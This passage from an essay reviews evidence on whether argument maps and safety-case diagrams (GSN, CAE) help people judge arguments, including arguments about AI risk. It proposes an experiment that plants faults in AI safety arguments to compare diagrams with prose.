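### Readers' votes on ten arguments about AI risk

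The same problems arise when people rank arguments that AI is dangerous, and planting a fault in an argument can't show who is right about its conclusion. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* summarized each argument with some counterarguments and asked readers to vote on them. Such a vote measures how persuasive an argument is, but not whether it is sound, which depends on whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them.

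The "second species" argument is that people dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI with even better abilities will dominate people. AI Impacts lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to dominate them. Another objection is that people may owe their position to culture more than to individual intelligence. Because the argument is vivid and easy to remember, someone who voted before thinking about these objections might rate it highly even if it fails.

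An argument can also be unpersuasive without containing anything false. The "large impacts" argument is that AI will have very large effects, and that large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. Both statements are plausible, but they support only the conclusion that the risk is higher than it would otherwise be. A reader might vote against the argument because it doesn't show that disaster is likely, even though that isn't its conclusion.

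One reader complained that at least half of the arguments were very poorly defined. If so, two people may vote differently only because they filled in the missing details differently. Drawing each argument as a diagram before the vote would reduce this problem.

It's also a mistake to add the ratings together. AI Impacts notes that the arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. The arguments about AI systems with bad goals, a second species and loss of control through human inferiority all depend on AI becoming much more capable than people. The tenth argument is that experts take the risk seriously, but the other nine may have persuaded those experts.

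Suppose a reader starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99, and each of ten arguments would double those odds on its own. If the arguments are independent, the reader should double the odds ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024 and gives a probability of 91%. If all ten are versions of a single argument, the reader should double the odds only once, which gives 2%, even though the ratings would be the same in both cases.

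The true answer for these ten arguments is presumably somewhere in between, but a poll about one argument at a time can't show where. The reader would have to work out which premises the arguments share, perhaps by drawing all ten in one diagram with a single box for each shared premise, and then judge how likely the conclusion is given the whole diagram.

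## Testing whether diagrams improve people's judgement

Drawing all ten arguments in one diagram would be a lot of work, and it's worth doing only if people judge arguments better with a diagram than with prose. They could judge better in three ways. They could understand the argument, which for diagram A means being able to explain how each piece of evidence is supposed to support G0. They could find its faults, such as the outside experts getting through only half of the tasks. Or they could reach the correct conclusion about whether to believe G0. A reader can do well on one of these and badly on another. They might explain the whole argument without noticing that the experts ran out of time, or notice it and still accept G0 because the automated scores impressed them.

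Drawing diagrams for a few months might improve someone's reasoning in general, even about plain text. Looking at a diagram might also help them judge the argument it shows. Most of the evidence is about the effect of training people to draw diagrams.

### Courses in argument mapping

Teachers call drawing arguments as boxes and arrows "argument mapping". Tim van Gelder built a first-year course around it at the University of Melbourne, using software called Reason!Able. *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming, 2004) reports students' scores on a 34-question multiple-choice test of critical thinking before and after the 12-week course. Among the 232 who took it both times, the average score rose from 18.8 to 22.4.

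Dividing that rise by the standard deviation of scores among American college students gives an effect size of 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.94. Such a rise would take a student from the middle of the class to the 79th percentile. The test questions were quite different from the mapping exercises, so the students hadn't simply practised for the test.

The study had no comparison group, though, and first-year students improve anyway. Using other research, van Gelder and colleagues estimated that students would have gained about 0.3 without the course, which leaves a gain of 0.5 from the course itself. Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, used a lower figure, 0.11, for a normal semester at university, which would attribute more of the gain to the course.

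By then van Gelder had pooled 26 before-and-after studies of mapping courses. The average gain was about 0.7, and it was 0.85 in the 15 courses where mapping was the main activity. Critical thinking courses of all kinds average 0.34. But the pooled studies had no comparison groups, so combining them measures the gain more precisely without showing what caused it. Van Gelder acknowledged that nobody had run a large randomised trial comparing a mapping course with a matched course without mapping.

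The gains might have come from van Gelder himself, who had invented the method and taught the course. Charles Twardy, a sceptic from Monash University, took over the teaching to find out. His paper, *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, reports that his class of about 135 gained 0.72, or 90% of what van Gelder's classes had gained, although he was a novice lecturer and thought he had taught the first half badly. Van Gelder's enthusiasm therefore explains little of the result. But Twardy's students did the same kind of intensive practice, so we can't tell from his class whether the maps mattered.

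Twardy thinks the maps helped, because a map shows a teacher exactly where a student has gone wrong. His students often drew two premises that needed each other as if they were separate reasons. They learned to check their maps with the "Rabbit Rule", which says that you can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits. This means that every important term in the conclusion has to appear in each reason for it.

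Diagram A breaks this rule. G0 mentions public tools, but G1 and G2 don't. The team needs to add a claim that its task list covers everything a novice can't already do with public tools. Someone could also find this gap in prose by underlining the words in G0 and looking for them in the rest of the text. So some of the habits students learn from mapping may not require a map.

### Separating the diagrams from the practice

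The Melbourne students used the software for an average of 10 hours, and those who used it longer tended to gain more (the correlation was 0.31). Perhaps 10 hours of well-designed practice on prose would have worked as well.

Butchart, Forster and colleagues (2009), in *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback*, give some reason to think so. They taught one Monash course in five ways over five semesters and measured the gains on the test used at Melbourne:

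| Version of the course | Students | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mapping, with software that marks each step | 43 | 0.45 |
| Mapping, without automated feedback | 41 | 0.22 |
| Peer Instruction: students vote on a question, argue with a neighbour and vote again | 40 | 0.40 |
| Exercises in looking for evidence against one's own view | 49 | 0.14 |
| Standard course | 65 | 0.19 |

Mapping without automated feedback did hardly better than the standard course. Peer Instruction, which used no maps, did nearly as well as the best mapping course. This suggests that feedback and discussion matter more than drawing, but the groups were small and the researchers couldn't assign students at random. The gap between the best mapping course and the standard one is 0.26, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. Butchart and colleagues say that nobody can reliably infer anything from these comparisons.

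Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, had a better comparison group. They tested 105 first-year students at Princeton who took a mapping seminar and 56 who didn't, most of whom had wanted a place. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, at the start and end of the semester. On average, the seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the others by 0.5.

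Cullen and colleagues report an effect size of 0.71, but this isn't directly comparable with Melbourne's 0.80, because they divided by the spread of the students' gains. Dividing by the spread of their scores, as at Melbourne, gives about 0.5. The seminar students also started with slightly lower scores than the comparison group. Adjusting for that reduces their advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5 and the effect size to about 0.4, which is still a worthwhile improvement for one course.

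The study also has some of the best evidence on understanding. A grader marked 15 essays from the seminar and 44 from a philosophy lecture course, all on the same topics and readings, without knowing which course each essay came from. The seminar essays scored higher for understanding of the arguments (an effect size of 0.97), accuracy (0.74) and structure (0.76).

However, the seminar students worked in classes of 15, with three instructors walking round to help, and spent five and a half hours a week on problem sets. The comparison students had no special practice in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues say that their design can't show how much of the improvement came from the diagrams. To find out, they began laboratory experiments in which one group learns from diagrams and another from matching prose.

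Two trials from Galway come closest to comparing mapping with equal practice in text. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2011) divided 81 psychology students between training in mapping, training in outlining and a control group. *The effects of argument mapping-infused critical thinking instruction on reflective judgement performance* (2015), by the same researchers, compared a mapping course with an outlining course, testing students immediately afterwards and again after six months.

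*An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (2012) compared mapping with no intervention in a study of 74 students. A difference between mapping and outlining would be much better evidence about diagrams. But an outline already places each reason under the claim it supports, so if the two methods tied, ordinary prose might still be worse than both.

### Reading a diagram instead of prose

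The Galway team also ran a 2010 experiment in which students had ten minutes to study an argument that computers can think, either as text or as a map, with 30 or 50 statements. The map readers remembered more. In *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) reported three further experiments, in which both reading and building maps improved immediate recall.

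In the memory test, students saw a statement followed by "because" or "but" and had to fill in the reason or objection. This is part of understanding, since it requires knowing which reason goes with which claim. But the maps used similar labels on their arrows, so the test may have favoured students who read the maps. The 2013 study also had a comprehension test, in which students said whether each of 12 statements was a reason for the main claim or an objection to it. Neither test required students to judge whether the argument was good, and people can remember a bad argument perfectly. The maps also didn't use GSN or CAE.

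Some other claims for diagrams rest only on users' opinions. The Princeton students gave an average of 4.9 out of 5 when asked whether the seminar had improved their ability to construct and evaluate written arguments. Van Gelder notes that mapping teachers think they can see it working in class, but adds that doctors once thought they could see the benefits of bleeding their patients. His own data are another reason to be cautious, because the Melbourne students' estimates of how many hours they had practised correlated only weakly with the software's records (0.22), and hours are much easier to judge than reasoning ability.

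*Knowledge-driven enhancements for task composition in bioinformatics* describes a tool that can present an argument as a picture or as text. Nine users preferred the picture and eight the text, but these preferences don't show which format helped them more.

### Holloway's alternatives for people who prefer words

Holloway, one of the two NASA researchers who examined the confidence methods, prefers text to diagrams. In *Safety Case Notations* (2008), Holloway wrote out a small GSN argument in five ways: ordinary prose, prose that labels each claim and piece of evidence, an indented outline, a two-column proof, and nested brackets like those of the programming language LISP.

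The two-column proof is the most interesting, because each statement has to come with its reason. Diagram A would look like this:

| Statement | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The model fails the tasks for which a novice would need help. | E1, E2 |
| 2. The tests drew out what the model can do. | E3 |
| 3. Novice attackers work without an expert's help. | Assumption |
| 4. The deployed model gives novice attackers no material help beyond public tools. | 1, 2, 3 |

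Here the assumption is one of the premises of the last step. In the GSN version it's at the side, where a reader might treat it as a footnote. In a long proof, though, readers have to keep looking up numbers to see what supports what.

Holloway didn't test any of the five notations. He wrote that apparently nobody had run an experiment comparing notations for safety arguments, probably because one would be hard to design. The best notation may depend on who is reading, and on whether it's worse to leave people unconvinced of a true claim or to convince them of a false one. For a safety case, convincing people of a false claim is usually worse.

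He expected safety engineers to settle on text eventually, as lawyers and philosophers have, but so far they haven't. Lawyers' use of prose is weak evidence anyway, since they may write it only because other lawyers do.

### The dispute over formal notation

Some researchers want to replace the ordinary sentences in GSN and CAE boxes with logical symbols that a computer can check. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* surveyed 20 papers that proposed making arguments more formal in this or other ways, and found that none had substantial evidence of a benefit.

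His main objection is that proof checkers, like the programs that check GSN diagrams, can't check what the words mean. He wrote a short program with two premises: the Desert Bank is a bank, and banks are next to rivers. The program correctly follows its rules and concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river.

Graydon then looked at the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found in three real safety cases. Sixteen involved using the wrong reasons for a claim, and ten involved misleading language. None of the 45 was strictly a fault of logical form, so it isn't clear that a proof checker would have caught any of them. Three safety cases are too few to show that faults of logical form are rare, but the papers that proposed checking for them gave no evidence that they are common.

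Formal notation also has drawbacks. Managers and mechanical engineers may not be able to read it, and the people writing it can make new mistakes. For example, one surveyed paper formalised the GSN rules in a way that banned goals from supporting other goals, although GSN allows this.

Rushby, who supports formal checking, argues that if machines check the logic, experts can spend their time on the evidence. Theorem provers have found subtle flaws in his own proofs. He called for experiments to test whether formalising safety cases helps, and Graydon credits him with being the only author in the survey to admit that the benefit was still a hypothesis.

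Graydon suggests several experiments, such as counting the formal fallacies that human reviewers miss and measuring how well managers and engineers understand formal and informal versions of an argument. Until such experiments show a benefit, formal notation seems a low priority for AI safety cases. Most of the doubts about diagram A concern whether the tests were good enough, which formal notation doesn't help to settle. The case for formal notation is stronger when an argument has hundreds of boxes, because nobody can keep all the connections in mind.

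### How far the results apply to AI risk

These studies mostly used material from philosophy, public affairs and everyday reasoning. The closest to AI risk was the Galway argument that computers can think, which doesn't cover the dangers of AI.

The students improved on questions unlike the ones they had practised, so a course in mapping would probably help a new analyst read arguments about AI. The benefit could come from the diagrams or the practice. An experienced safety reviewer has less to learn and may gain much less.

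It is harder to predict whether a diagram will help someone review a particular AI argument. A safety case can be far longer than 50 statements, and longer prose makes it harder to connect a claim on page 3 with a test on page 90. That would make diagrams more useful than they were in Galway. But in the bioinformatics study, more than half of the biologists overrode the tool's conclusions with what they already knew about the data. Someone who has worked on AI risk for ten years may likewise judge an argument by their own knowledge and opinions, whether it is presented as a diagram or as prose.

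### An experiment that would test diagrams directly

A university or an AI company could test this with planted faults, as one would test judges. The researchers start with two AI safety arguments of about 30 boxes each, one of them an expanded diagram A, with short extracts from the evidence. Experts check both until they can't find any more faults. The researchers then make a faulty copy of each with six faults, and write down in advance which format should make each one easier to find:

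| Planted fault | Who should find it more easily |
| --- | --- |
| A claim has no support. | GSN readers, who can see the empty space |
| Two supposedly independent claims rest on the same test. | GSN readers, who can see both arrows |
| "Novice" changes meaning halfway through. | prose readers, if they read from start to finish |
| The argument leaves out a type of attack. | prose readers, if diagrams make an argument look complete |
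| A test was on an older version of the model. | neither |
| The outside experts ran out of time. | neither |

Each participant reviews one faulty argument and one sound one, without knowing how many are faulty. The researchers randomly assign each participant to read both arguments as prose, as GSN, or as prose with GSN beside it. Everyone has the same time limit and an hour's practice at finding faults in their assigned format. The prose has to be well written, because bad prose would bias the comparison in favour of diagrams. Someone outside the project should check that all the versions have the same content.

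The researchers score understanding, fault-finding and conclusions separately. To test understanding, they ask questions such as "If the results of the extra training were wrong, which claims would lose support?" To test fault-finding, they count how many planted faults each participant identifies and explains correctly, and how many false alarms they raise by complaining about things that aren't faults. Two experts who don't know which format the participant saw decide whether each unexpected complaint is justified, since a participant may find a real fault that everyone else missed. Finally, participants say whether they would accept each argument, and they are scored as correct if they accept the sound one and reject the faulty one.

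With 64 people for each format, or 192 in total, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two formats. The researchers could start with engineering students but would need to repeat the experiment with professional reviewers. They should also record whether the people given both formats use the diagram. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a review of research on pictures for probability problems, notes that some people ignore the pictures because they find them confusing or don't trust them.

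The clearest evidence against diagrams would be if GSN readers accepted the faulty arguments more often than prose readers did. Another result against them would be if GSN readers found more planted faults but raised so many more false alarms that they were no better at telling sound arguments from faulty ones. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret because, with 64 people per format, the margin of error is about a third of a standard deviation either way. An observed difference of zero would therefore rule out a large benefit but not a small one. If neither GSN alone nor GSN with prose did better than prose alone, a company that draws diagrams only for its reviewers would have little reason to continue.

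Even then, drawing a diagram might still help its author. To test that, researchers could give authors test reports with an important gap, ask half the authors to draw the argument and half to write an outline, and count how many in each group notice the gap.
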